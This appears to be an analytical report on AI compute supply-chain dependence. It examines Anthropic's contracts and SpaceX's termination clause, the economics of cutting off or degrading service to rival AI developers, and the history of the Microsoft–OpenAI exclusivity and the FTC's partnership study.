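| Amazon | About $110 billion | Cloud computing |
| Nscale and Lambda, two newer cloud companies | Up to $86 billion | $34.9 billion of Lambda's part ends if Lambda can't secure a lease on its site |
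| Microsoft | About $31 billion | Cloud computing |

These contracts run for different lengths of time, so the amounts don't show how much compute each company provides today. Anthropic also has a conditional agreement with AMD.

Anthropic's commitments, including leases, total about $895 billion. About $214 billion of this is conditional on events such as a supplier raising money or obtaining permits, or belongs to contracts that someone can terminate. Cape Fear Advisors noted that Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of the conditional part after September 2027. Much of the capacity meant to protect Anthropic against losing SpaceX would therefore arrive months after SpaceX could leave. Anthropic warned investors that contracted capacity could come late, cost more or never arrive if its suppliers' lenders reduce their lending.

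Under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic's plan for its own data centres, partners find the land, power and buildings and run the sites, and Anthropic leases the chips. Forlini reports rent of $125.2 billion over five years. Anthropic is also buying some of the power supply directly. Hong (2026), in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*, describes the largest purchase of generating equipment by any AI company.

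"Its own" is a loose description, however, because Anthropic would still depend on landlords and their lenders. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. The landlords and lenders have little reason to weaken Claude, which makes a deliberate cut-off less likely, but they could go bankrupt or finish a site a year late.

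### Replacing the lost chips

A developer that loses a supplier must first find somewhere else to run its work. SpaceX told the SEC in June that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because frontier compute was scarce. The same shortage would make that capacity hard for Anthropic to replace. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* shows that a developer with enormous revenue can sign contracts quickly. But most of that capacity will arrive over several years, and Anthropic began looking because demand for its products was unexpectedly high.

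Anthropic's chances would depend partly on what SpaceX did with the chips. If SpaceX leased them to Google, Google might need less of its own capacity and could sell more to Anthropic. If SpaceX used them to train Grok, there would be less compute for everyone else. Anthropic would therefore find it harder to recover if SpaceX cut it off to strengthen Grok than if SpaceX leased the chips to another company.

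If Anthropic lost SpaceX as a supplier, it could keep serving customers by taking chips away from research. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. Suppose customers use 30 of every 100 units of compute and research uses the other 70. If SpaceX supplies a third of the total, Anthropic could lose that third and still serve every customer, but research would fall by nearly half, to about 37 units. If SpaceX supplies half, research would fall by more than 70%, to 20 units.

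Those figures assume that any work can run on any chip. Anthropic can copy the numbers that make up a trained model to any computer with enough memory, but it can't do the same with all of its software. SpaceX's data centres use Nvidia GPUs, whereas Google and Amazon mainly want customers to use their own chips, TPUs and Trainium. To move a model from one kind of chip to another, engineers have to:

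- rewrite or replace the low-level routines that carry out the calculations, since those written for Nvidia's CUDA software don't run on TPUs or Trainium;
- divide the model among the chips in a new way, because each kind has a different amount of memory and different connections to its neighbours;
- check that the model still gives equally good answers, because chips round numbers differently and small errors can build up;
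- tune the software for speed, since a chip that runs at half its potential is only worth half a chip.

Moving to another cloud with Nvidia GPUs avoids most of the rewriting. Engineers would still have to adapt to a different network and storage system, move large amounts of data and set up security again.

Anthropic has already done much of this work. Its software for spreading jobs over four companies' chips took "years of significant investment", according to the prospectus passage that Forlini quotes. If chips were available, Anthropic could probably take days or weeks to move a model that already runs on all four. A developer that had used only Nvidia GPUs would need much longer and have to do the work while it was losing capacity.

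Training is harder to move than inference. Engineers can save a half-trained model on GPUs and try to continue on TPUs, but if its quality then falls suddenly, they may have to work out whether the new chips or the training itself caused the fall. A developer also couldn't replace a large training cluster by renting a few thousand chips in each of twenty places.

### Ninety days against the time to recover

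The timeline below assumes that SpaceX gives notice under both agreements as early as possible and that Anthropic gets no warning. It also assumes that Parekh's totals are for the end of each year and that the growth comes from other suppliers at an even pace. Anthropic would then gain 4.5 gigawatts during 2027, or about 0.375 gigawatts a month.

| Date | Supply from SpaceX | What Anthropic could have by then |
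|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | SpaceX gives notice under one agreement | Its existing chips at other suppliers, mostly busy with research |
| 1 February | SpaceX still provides everything | Many customer requests moved to other suppliers' chips |
| 1 March | SpaceX gives notice under the other agreement | Perhaps some extra short-term capacity at a high price |
| 1 April | One agreement ends | About 1.1 gigawatts of new capacity that Anthropic had already ordered |
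| 30 May | The other agreement ends | About 1.9 gigawatts of new capacity already ordered |
| December | None | New contracts to replace SpaceX, if Anthropic signs them as quickly as it did in 2026, but not necessarily working chips |
| 2028 or later | None | A new data centre that someone began planning in January 2027 |

On these assumptions, Anthropic's total capacity would hardly shrink. If SpaceX supplied a third of the original 5 gigawatts, Anthropic would have 5 + 1.9 − 1.7 = 5.2 gigawatts on 30 May, compared with 6.9 gigawatts if SpaceX had stayed. Anthropic would be about four and a half months behind its plan. If SpaceX supplied only 22%, the delay would be about three months. If it supplied half, the delay would be nearly seven months and total capacity would fall to 4.4 gigawatts.

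A delay of four or five months would not bankrupt a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue. It could still do serious competitive damage by using up most of the six-month lead that Goldstein and Salib describe. Late deliveries from other suppliers would lengthen the delay. Anthropic could shorten it by improving its software so that each answer takes less computing, or by concentrating its research on one important model.

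Anthropic also intends to replace its expensive short-term compute as its long-term capacity arrives, and Cape Fear Advisors considers SpaceX the first supplier Anthropic would give up. If SpaceX ended the contract in April 2027, it would hurt Anthropic, but the same termination two years later might save Anthropic money, once it has enough other capacity. This makes 2027 the most dangerous period, and postponing SpaceX's right to leave by another year would protect Anthropic much better. Until then, the clause gives SpaceX bargaining power over the price, even if SpaceX never gives notice.

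A start-up such as Reflection AI, which has a similar clause in its lease, might not survive losing its supplier. If a young company relies on one data centre and has little revenue, it can't move customer work elsewhere or pay extra for scarce chips, and its investors may lose confidence before the notice period ends.

### A map of the wider supply network

Anthropic's contracts don't show whether the rest of the industry is equally exposed. In a study published in November 2026, Cen and colleagues looked for the companies whose failure would affect the most others. For each developer they started from, they searched Google month by month from November 2022 to October 2026, using words such as "partnership", "investment" and "acquisition". They then used a language model to extract the relationships, running it twice on every document. After merging duplicates and dropping rarely mentioned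 names, they had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links.

In a hand check of 50 randomly chosen relationships, the labels were correct in 45 cases, one deal was wrongly marked as only proposed, and the sources for the other four could no longer be checked. That is a good result for automated reading, but a sample of 50 could easily miss less common mistakes, and it can't be used to estimate how many private deals the search never found.

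Cen and colleagues looked for possible chokepoints by using an algorithm to sort organisations into groups with many links among themselves, then counting each organisation's partners outside its group. A company with many outside partners connects different parts of the industry, so its problems could spread widely. In compute and hardware, Nvidia had 165 outside partners, while AMD had 48 and Microsoft and Google had 46 each. The counts for the leaders in AI models were closer together, at 213 for OpenAI, 177 for Google and 168 for Anthropic.

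These counts fit the view that Nvidia is hard to avoid and that model buyers have several large suppliers to choose from. But they are a poor guide to which companies are irreplaceable. TSMC had only 27 outside partners, fewer than Intel or OpenAI, yet none of the relatively few companies it sells to could easily replace it. A separate ranking by closeness to the start of the supply chain puts TSMC first, followed by Groq and Crusoe. Those two face plenty of competition, so a high rank doesn't prove that a company is essential either.

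Cen and colleagues also conclude that the network has become more concentrated, but their evidence is mixed. The share of links held by the top 10% of organisations has risen since late 2023, but so has the equivalent number of equal-sized companies, which normally means that concentration is falling. Both can happen when many small firms join a market while several large ones grow together. The study does not measure contract lengths or spare chips, so it can't show how long a customer would take to recover from a cut-off.

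### Which layers have substitutes

Model access is the easiest layer to replace, as Windsurf's survival showed, because several companies now sell models good enough for most business uses. A customer that switches may lose quality or have to rewrite its instructions to the model, but it doesn't have to wait for anyone to build a replacement.

In normal times, a developer can switch cloud providers, since at least half a dozen companies rent out large numbers of AI chips. In the present shortage, it can probably replace a few thousand chips within weeks but not a few hundred thousand. Data centres with a working power supply are even harder to replace, because a new one takes years to build and other tenants have already reserved many of those under construction.

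The few developers that have already adapted their software to other chips have real substitutes for Nvidia's. But two of the main alternatives belong to Google and Amazon, which also compete with those developers. Buying TPUs through Broadcom gives Anthropic more control over where the chips run, but Google still designs them.

There is no adequate substitute for TSMC in making the most advanced chips, or for ASML's most advanced machines. Anthropic's use of four kinds of chip offers it little protection, because TSMC manufactures nearly all of them. A developer that could not get new chips could survive for some time on the ones it already had, but it could not expand. However, neither TSMC nor ASML competes with AI developers. The suppliers that do compete with them mostly control cloud capacity and chip designs, and a developer's ability to survive losing one of those suppliers depends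 on how much alternative supply it arranged before receiving notice of the cut-off.

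## Whether cutting off a rival pays

If SpaceX cut off Anthropic in 2027, it could set Anthropic back by several months but would lose its largest tenant. For decades, many economists doubted that a supplier could have a reason to accept such a loss.

### The single monopoly profit

From the 1950s, lawyers and economists associated with the University of Chicago argued that a monopolist can take only one monopoly profit from a chain of products, so it gains nothing by excluding the companies that buy from it. Suppose one company owns all the compute in a market and spends $20 to supply a unit. A developer spends another $30 turning that unit into a service that a customer will pay $100 for. The owner can charge the developer up to $70 for the unit and keep $50. If it shuts the developer out and provides the service itself, also for $30, it still keeps $50. If the developer needs to spend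 only $20 where the owner would spend $30, the owner can charge up to $80 and keep $60, so shutting the developer out would cost it $10.

The argument only works if the owner can charge the full price. A long contract may fix the rent below that price, or a regulator may cap it. Verizon faced such a cap in the *Trinko* case, so it earned little from competitors' orders and had a motive to fill them slowly. A price cap on compute would give its owner the same motive.

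The economist Michael Whinston found other exceptions to the Chicago argument. His *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (1989) examines tying, in which a company sells one product only to customers who also take another. The argument can fail if the second product has few sellers and large economies of scale, and if some customers can use it without the first. Frontier AI fits these conditions fairly well. Training a model costs so much that a developer with fewer customers may be unable to keep up, and most of Anthropic's compute probably comes from companies other than SpaceX. SpaceX can't use the rent on its own chips to collect the profit that Anthropic earns on Google's, but it might reduce that profit by disrupting Anthropic's work.

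Competition between suppliers stops SpaceX from charging a monopoly price, so the Chicago argument doesn't apply, but it also lets Anthropic switch to another supplier. A cut-off is therefore most tempting when a developer signed its lease in a competitive market and a shortage has since removed its alternatives.

### Raising a rival's costs

A supplier can profit from making a rival's business more expensive without driving it out. Krattenmaker and Salop (1986), in *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, studied contracts in which a supplier agrees to refuse a buyer's competitors or charge them more. The same logic applies when the supplier and the favoured buyer are one company. They proposed a test with two steps:

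1. Does the conduct unavoidably and significantly raise competitors' costs?
2. If so, does that allow the excluding company to raise its own price above the competitive level?

They expected few claims of exclusion to pass both steps. SpaceX might pass the first. The research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated in the second quarter of 2026 that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, software changes and slower service. But SpaceX would probably fail the second step, because Grok's customers could still turn to OpenAI or Google if SpaceX raised prices. Those two companies would get most of the benefit of a weaker Anthropic, while SpaceX would bear the whole cost of the cut-off. Google would have a better chance of passing the second step if it cut off Anthropic, because its Gemini models already have many of the customers Anthropic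 wants.

Krattenmaker and Salop also described how a company can raise all its competitors' costs by keeping so much of an input from them that the remaining supply becomes more expensive. SpaceX could do this only by using the chips itself or leaving them idle, not by leasing them to another developer.

Wesley Liebeler, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected that their test would accept a company's greater efficiency as a defence only in "extreme circumstances". His objection matters for compute because a company that takes back its chips to train a better model of its own both raises a rival's costs and improves its own product. The rise in the rival's costs doesn't show which effect the company wanted.

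### Protecting a future position

Some cut-offs may lose money now but protect a more valuable business later. Carlton and Waldman showed in *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power* (2002) that a monopolist can use tying to keep its monopoly in later periods or extend it into a new market. Their explanation depends on entry costs and on network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it.

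A cloud provider might profit from cutting off a developer if the lost income makes it unprofitable for the developer to become a rival. In a hypothetical example, a developer would have to spend $10 billion to start a competing cloud business. It expects to earn $5 billion from AI models this year and $7 billion from models and cloud services later, so entry is worthwhile. If the provider cuts it off and it loses the first $5 billion, the remaining $7 billion doesn't cover the cost of entry and the developer stays out. The provider might accept losing $3 billion of rent this year to protect $6 billion of later profit.

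This motive fits Nvidia and the big cloud companies better than SpaceX, which has no established cloud monopoly to protect. Anthropic arranges some of its own data centres and buys Google-designed chips through Broadcom, so its growth could eventually make it less dependent on both Nvidia and the clouds. Nvidia also benefits from network effects because programmers have written so much software for CUDA. *Tying with Network Effects* explains how a company can use its hold over one product to give a second product an early lead in users, which makes competing products less attractive. A chip maker could try this by offering scarce chips only to customers who also take its networking equipment or software.

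SpaceX might have another long-term motive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI improve the next generation of AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. If a lead in AI does grow this way, delaying a competitor by five months could be worth far more than a year of its customers' business. Nobody can reliably estimate that value, so a supplier that believed in it could use it to justify almost any short-term loss.

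### The profit condition

In the simplest case, a cut-off pays if

*L* × *d* × *m* > (*R* − *A*) + *k* × *V*

where

- *L* is the value of the sales that the rival loses;
- *d* is the share of those sales that moves to the supplier's own models;
- *m* is the supplier's profit margin on the sales it gains;
- *R* is the rental margin that the supplier gives up, meaning the rent minus costs that end with the lease, such as electricity;
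- *A* is what the supplier earns by letting the capacity to someone else or using it itself;
- *k* is the fraction of the rival that the supplier owns;
- *V* is the fall in the rival's value.

The left side is the gain from weakening the rival. The right side is the rent that the supplier fails to replace, plus its loss as an investor. The supplier has already paid for the chips, so their purchase price doesn't affect the decision. If the supplier needs a chip to serve the customers it has won, it can't also rent that chip to another company, so the same chip can't count towards both the gain and the replacement rent.

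The example below applies this to two suppliers, a landlord and an investor. The landlord resembles SpaceX, which isn't known to own any of Anthropic. The investor resembles Google, which owned 13.4% of Anthropic at its November 2026 IPO, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). All amounts are for one year, except the fall in the value of the shares.

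| Quantity | Landlord | Investor | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's lost sales, *L* | $13.4 billion | $13.4 billion | Assumed: 20% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion |
| Share moving to the supplier, *d* | 15% | 35% | Assumed, using market shares |
| Margin, *m* | 60% | 60% | Assumed |
| Gain, *L* × *d* × *m* | $1.2 billion | $2.8 billion | Calculated |
| Rental margin lost, *R* | $29.8 billion | $13.2 billion | Assumed: 80% of rent; rent from Anthropic's filings |
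| Loss on shares, *k* × *V* | None | $14.7 billion | Assumed: a 10% fall in a stake worth about $147 billion |

The landlord's rent is the $3.1 billion a month that Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX at the full rate. The investor's rent is the yearly average of the $121.3 billion that Anthropic has committed to pay Google between April 2026 and July 2033.

Customers who leave Anthropic are assumed to divide among the other suppliers in proportion to the Menlo Ventures market shares for 2025. Google has 21 of the 60 percentage points of the market that Anthropic doesn't have, so it would get 35% of those customers. All the suppliers smaller than Google and OpenAI would together get 20%, so the 15% assumed for Grok alone is probably too high. The assumed margin of 60% is lower than Anthropic's own margin seems to be. Kahn reported that serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first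 half of 2026, on revenue of $16.28 billion, although that cost excludes research.

The result depends mostly on what happens to the empty chips:

| Market for compute | Landlord's result | Investor's result |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage: another customer takes all the chips at once, for the same rent | Gains $1.2 billion | Loses $11.9 billion |
| Some delay: the chips stand empty for three months, then earn the same rent | Loses $6.2 billion | Loses $15.2 billion |
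| Spare capacity: half the chips stand empty all year | Loses $13.7 billion | Loses $18.5 billion |

Cutting off a rival breaks even for the owner if the chips then go unrented for about 15 days. If the customers it gained stayed for three years, the break-even period would be about six weeks. Even a small chance of the chips going unrented for a long time would therefore outweigh the benefit to Grok.

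### Shortage and spare capacity

A developer is most exposed to a cut-off when chips are scarce. The owner then loses little rent, because it can quickly find another customer, and gains more, because the developer can't find other chips and loses more sales. When there is spare capacity, the owner loses more rent and gains less, because it struggles to find another customer and the developer can easily find another supplier.

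Musk's reason for wanting a short lease fits this pattern. Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, quotes his warning that SpaceX might need the chips back "if compute gets super tight". SpaceX seems to have little trouble finding tenants now. Kowalski (2026), in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*, reports Musk as saying that Google wants to add to the capacity it already rents for $920 million a month. He has an interest in making demand sound strong, but SpaceX told the SEC much the same in June. But if SpaceX gave Anthropic's chips to Google, Gemini might gain the customers that Grok was supposed to win.

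SpaceX could also use the chips for Grok, but some would be of limited use. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had tried to connect Colossus 1 to two data centres more than ten miles away, but ran into communication delays between the sites, an ageing network and a mixture of chip generations. SpaceX would have more reason to take back Anthropic's capacity at Colossus 2, which has newer, more uniform chips and where SpaceX was training Grok 5 in May.

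SpaceX's recent behaviour suggests that it values rental income over some of its own projects. Udinmwen reports that Musk has sidelined internal work such as Grok Imagine, an image and video tool, and warned engineers that they could be fired for wasting GPUs. SpaceX's priorities could change if Grok became more popular or rents fell.

### How an ownership stake changes the result

In the example, Google loses money even during a shortage. If all of Anthropic's lost sales went to Gemini, Google would gain about $8.1 billion, well below the $14.7 billion loss on its Anthropic shares. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a share price reflects many years of profit and the gain covers only one year. But Google's expected gain of $2.8 billion a year would have to continue for more than five years to cover the loss. If Anthropic were in trouble for that long, its shares would probably fall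 by more than 10%.

Amazon has even less to gain from a cut-off, because its Nova models have far fewer customers than Gemini. Lichtenberg values Amazon's 14.6% stake in Anthropic at about $161 billion, so a 10% fall in that value would cost Amazon about $16.1 billion. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if fully converted, but a 12% limit currently prevents this. Amazon and Google also earn fees when they resell Claude. Sales through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

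Even a small stake in its tenant could deter a landlord from cutting the tenant off. At Anthropic's reported valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 10% fall would erase $150 billion. A landlord with a 0.8% stake would lose $1.2 billion, which would cancel its entire gain from a cut-off during a shortage. Anthropic could in principle protect itself by paying SpaceX partly in shares, although SpaceX would then also have a reason to compete less hard against Claude.

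Amazon and Google would lose money if Anthropic's share price fell, even though their shares have no vote. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these shares generally turn into voting shares when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. An investor could therefore sell before cutting off supply, but a stake worth over $100 billion would be hard to sell quickly without lowering the price.

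A stake can also put other developers at risk. Amazon profits from Anthropic's success, so it has an extra reason to give OpenAI or a start-up worse service. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it could be disadvantaged in the same way, because cloud companies may give priority to "competitors in which they have invested". Managers may also care more about their own products than about a gain on paper, in which case a stake does less to deter them from cutting off the developer they invested in than its financial value would imply.

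### A formal model of worse service

A supplier can also weaken a rival by giving it slower or less reliable service. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this for companies that sell access to AI models. The model has one supplier with its own application, several identical rival applications that depend on the supplier, and customers who each choose an application.

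The companies move in two stages. The supplier first sets an access price and decides how good its service will be for itself and for each rival. The rivals see these terms and decide whether to enter. Those that enter then choose how much effort to put into their applications, set their prices and compete for customers.

Besanson makes three main assumptions. An application's quality is a weighted average of the AI service behind it and the developer's own effort. Better service becomes increasingly expensive to provide. And rivals are less likely to enter, or more likely to leave, if their service gets worse. Under these assumptions, the supplier gives its own application better service than its rivals' if

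*α* × *m* × *S* × (1 − *S* + *r*) > *p* × *ρ* × *η* / *q*

The left side is the supplier's gain from attracting customers to its own application, and the right side is the access revenue it loses as rivals leave. Here *α* is the weight of the AI service in an application's quality, *m* is the margin on the supplier's own application, *S* is that application's market share, and *r* is each rival's share. On the right, *p* is the access price, *ρ* is the chance that a rival enters, *q* is the quality of its service, and *η* measures how strongly entry responds to quality.

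The gap in service grows when the AI service matters more to customers or when the supplier's own application earns more. It shrinks when access is more expensive or rivals are quicker to leave. In an extension to the model, the supplier treats everyone equally at first to attract developers. Once switching has become difficult, it worsens the developers' service until staying is only just worthwhile.

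Another extension covers a supplier that keeps its best model from some customers. The supplier gains more when the gap between its best and ordinary models is wider, and when it excludes a larger share of customers. Competitors may struggle to eliminate this advantage by offering faster service. Besanson accepts that a supplier may have a good safety reason for such limits.

Besanson then estimates how large the gap might be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Google scores about 0.27 and OpenAI 0.20, while Anthropic's consumer business scores 0.02, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from the customers it would harm. Anthropic has a stronger motive in coding, where Claude Code competes with tools made by Anthropic's customers.

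These numbers deserve little weight, because the formula doesn't seem to produce them. The paper sets *α* at 0.8 and *m* at 0.4 for Google, with 20 rivals. With those values, the left side of the condition can't exceed about 0.08 at any market share. The gap is the left side minus the right side, divided by a cost factor that the paper sets at 1, yet the published figure for Google is more than three times 0.08. The directions of the effects are more credible, because they follow from a simple trade-off between access fees and the supplier's own sales.

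The model also assumes that each rival pays a fixed fee. Most businesses pay for what they use, so worse service would reduce a supplier's revenue even from rivals that stay, and the real motive to worsen it is probably weaker than in the model. The model has only one supplier, so it doesn't explicitly let rivals switch to another, although *η* roughly allows for this. Besanson doesn't measure actual delays or faults, but proposes looking for them by sending identical requests through a company's own application and through its API.

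The model is less useful for an eviction from a data centre, because it leaves out the supplier's income from re-letting the capacity and its losses on any stake in the rival. Including the re-letting income would strengthen the motive to evict during a shortage, and including the losses would weaken it for Google and Amazon, which hold such stakes.

### Demanding a higher rent

A supplier could instead threaten to cut off a customer to get a higher price. Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist, suggested this on the *All-In* podcast in November 2026. 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026) reports his argument that, if compute became scarcer, SpaceX could cancel the lease and sign a new one at two to three times the price, and that Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept.

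Palihapitiya's plan is hold-up because it keeps Anthropic as a tenant, although his name for it, "the kingmaking move", sounds like foreclosure. The plan also depends on his forecast that newly elected Democratic governors would remove tax breaks for data centres and slow down construction. In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had campaigned for a pause in approving new data centres.

Musk replied on X that the clause works both ways, since SpaceX's revenue would fall if compute became plentiful and cheap, and that neither company should complain about how the gamble turned out. He is right that Anthropic could then leave or demand a lower rent, but the companies' risks are not equal. SpaceX would lose income, while Anthropic could both pay more and fall behind its competitors.

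Doubling the rent would bring it to $6.2 billion a month, more than Anthropic's monthly revenue of $5.6 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic could pay that for a while, since Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before it sold shares to the public, but it would agree to the increase only if leaving were worse.

PitchBook's estimate gives a rough limit on how far SpaceX could use Anthropic's moving costs to raise the rent. If those costs have grown in line with the rent since June, an emergency move would now cost about $7 billion to $12 billion. If other suppliers had enough chips at SpaceX's current price, SpaceX could ask for at most a fifth to a third more over the next year before Anthropic did better by leaving. For the rent to double or triple, other compute would have to become much more expensive or run out. A supplier with no AI model of its own would also raise its price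 in such a market.

In the profit condition, a large rise in market rents makes *A* greater than *R*, so ending the lease is profitable even if no customers move to Grok. An eviction during a boom is therefore weak evidence that a supplier wanted to harm a rival. SpaceX's response to a good offer would be stronger evidence. If Anthropic offers to pay as much as any other customer would, and SpaceX refuses without having a better use for the chips, SpaceX is probably trying to weaken Anthropic rather than earn more rent.

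The two can still overlap. A much higher rent would leave Anthropic with less money for research, so hold-up could delay its next model even if SpaceX only wanted the cash. SpaceX might then welcome the delay, and accept a greater risk of losing its tenant than an ordinary landlord would.

### Reputation with other tenants

Most of SpaceX's known tenants also build AI models, so if it evicted one competitor, the others would wonder whether they were next. Kowalski reports that Google can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027. If Google demanded a 10% discount to compensate for the greater risk, SpaceX would lose $1.1 billion a year, nearly all of the landlord's gain in the example. The same discount for the unnamed customer that pays $1.11 billion a month would bring the loss to $2.4 billion a year, twice the gain.

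Musk seems to understand the value of reassurance. In July 2026 he promised not to sabotage Anthropic, according to Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026). The promise probably isn't enforceable, but it would make evicting Anthropic more embarrassing and give other tenants a clearer reason to distrust him if he did.

A supplier's concern for its reputation protects tenants less during a shortage, because tenants who dislike what happened to Anthropic may have no other supplier to turn to. They could refuse to renew once chips became plentiful, but this would worry a supplier less if it expected the shortage to last or planned to use all its chips itself.

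Experience with model access suggests that customers forgive a cut-off quite easily. Anthropic cut off Windsurf in June 2025, yet Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times that of a year earlier. Most of its customers had no plans to join OpenAI and could reasonably assume that they would not be cut off. SpaceX's tenants have more in common with one another, and each spends enough to negotiate its own protection. SpaceX could try to reassure them by presenting an eviction as a response to dangerous AI, which might work if they believed that SpaceX could never say the same of their own models.

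Concern for its reputation deters a supplier only from cut-offs that its other customers can see. A supplier that wants to hold back a rival without alarming those customers therefore has good reason to slow the rival's service rather than end it.

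## Exclusive contracts and preferential supply

A supplier can hold back a rival without ending or slowing anyone's service by promising its capacity to another customer. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 chips in a data centre and commits 70,000 of them to a partner for three years. A rival developer that needs 50,000 connected chips can't train its next model there, even if the cloud company will sell it the remaining 30,000.

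A contract can also bind the buyer. If a large developer agrees to buy compute from only one cloud company, an arrangement lawyers call exclusive dealing, other cloud companies lose an order that might have paid for their next data centre. Smaller developers may then have fewer suppliers to choose from, although they had no part in the agreement. A right of first refusal is a milder version, which obliges the developer to offer its business to one supplier before going elsewhere.

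### Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI had the best-known exclusive contract in AI, which they have gradually dismantled. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. It invested another $10 billion in January 2023, when the companies confirmed that Microsoft's cloud, Azure, would run all of OpenAI's research, products and API services.

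The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers in the United Kingdom, later examined the contract. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft had to build a series of supercomputers and OpenAI had to buy them. The contract, which was due to run until 2030, restricted OpenAI both as a buyer of compute and as a seller of models. OpenAI couldn't turn to Google when Microsoft ran short of chips, and Amazon couldn't host OpenAI's models for its cloud customers.

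| From | Where OpenAI could get compute | Where OpenAI's products could run |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft only | Azure only |
| January 2025 | Microsoft had first refusal on new capacity; OpenAI could also build its own, mainly for research and training | API on Azure only |
| October 2025 | Any supplier | API on Azure only, except for US national security customers; other products on any cloud |
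| April 2026 | Any supplier | Any cloud, though new products normally reach Azure first |

Microsoft (2025) announced the right of first refusal in January, on the day OpenAI announced Stargate, a data centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. Stargate planned to invest $100 billion at first, which would have needed Microsoft's permission under the old terms.

OpenAI restructured in October as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft (2025) announced that it would give up its right of first refusal, while OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft kept a stake of about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion. It also kept its exclusive rights over the API until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which an independent panel would have to verify.

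Azure's remaining exclusivity soon caused trouble. In February 2026, Amazon promised to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. In return, OpenAI expanded its $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud by $100 billion over eight years, according to the website index.vn. Microsoft said in a joint statement with OpenAI that Azure remained the only cloud for "stateless" APIs, which handle each request without remembering earlier ones. Stateless requests resulting from OpenAI's work with Amazon would also have to run on Azure. According to index.vn, the Financial Times reported in March that Microsoft was considering legal action.

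Microsoft and OpenAI settled the matter on 27 April. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could serve all its products "across any cloud provider". Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap.

In practice, the 2025 changes did most to free OpenAI to buy from other cloud providers. Foley (2026) notes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google before the April announcement. The April change mattered more for sales, because it let OpenAI reach businesses that preferred other clouds. OpenAI's chief revenue officer had complained that month that the Microsoft partnership limited its ability to reach these businesses.

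OpenAI still cannot easily leave its cloud suppliers. It has promised to spend $250 billion with Microsoft and $138 billion with Amazon, so a smaller cloud company can compete only for whatever OpenAI needs beyond that. Some exclusivity also remains, as Amazon's cloud reportedly became the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, an OpenAI product for businesses.

### The FTC's study of three partnerships

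In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, to provide information about their partnerships under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies provided contracts, their reasons for the deals, and internal analyses of competition, up to September 2024. FTC staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). They concealed company names and many details to protect trade secrets, so it is often unclear which partnership had which term.

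All three partnerships combined an investment with a promise to buy cloud services from the investor. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which had promised to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud. Google had invested $2.55 billion, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. The staff called this "circular spending". Internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the investment and the spending commitment as linked, although one cloud company had publicly described them as separate decisions. One cloud company listed the chance of a large spending commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

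A competing cloud company may therefore have to offer both cheap compute and a large investment to win such a customer. Shishene Jing, who worked on the study at the FTC, argues that this shuts out companies such as CoreWeave, which may offer equally good service but have much less money to invest.

Several contracts also restricted the developers' dealings with other companies. In at least one partnership, the developer couldn't release a new model through its own API before offering it on its partner's cloud. It also couldn't draw customers away from its partner by keeping a substantially better model for its own API. These terms don't stop the developer from selling elsewhere.

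The cloud companies learned a great deal about developers they might compete with. At least one saw its partner's weekly revenue trends and number of API customers. Another had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. Employees of one partner sometimes worked inside the other. One cloud company valued its partnership partly because it helped predict what infrastructure AI would need several years later.

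The staff thought the partnerships could cause three kinds of harm:

- cloud companies might limit the compute available to other developers, or exclusive terms might deprive competing clouds of large customers;
- developers might find it too expensive to leave, because of their spending commitments or because they had adapted their software to one company's chips;
- cloud companies might use what they learned to build competing products.

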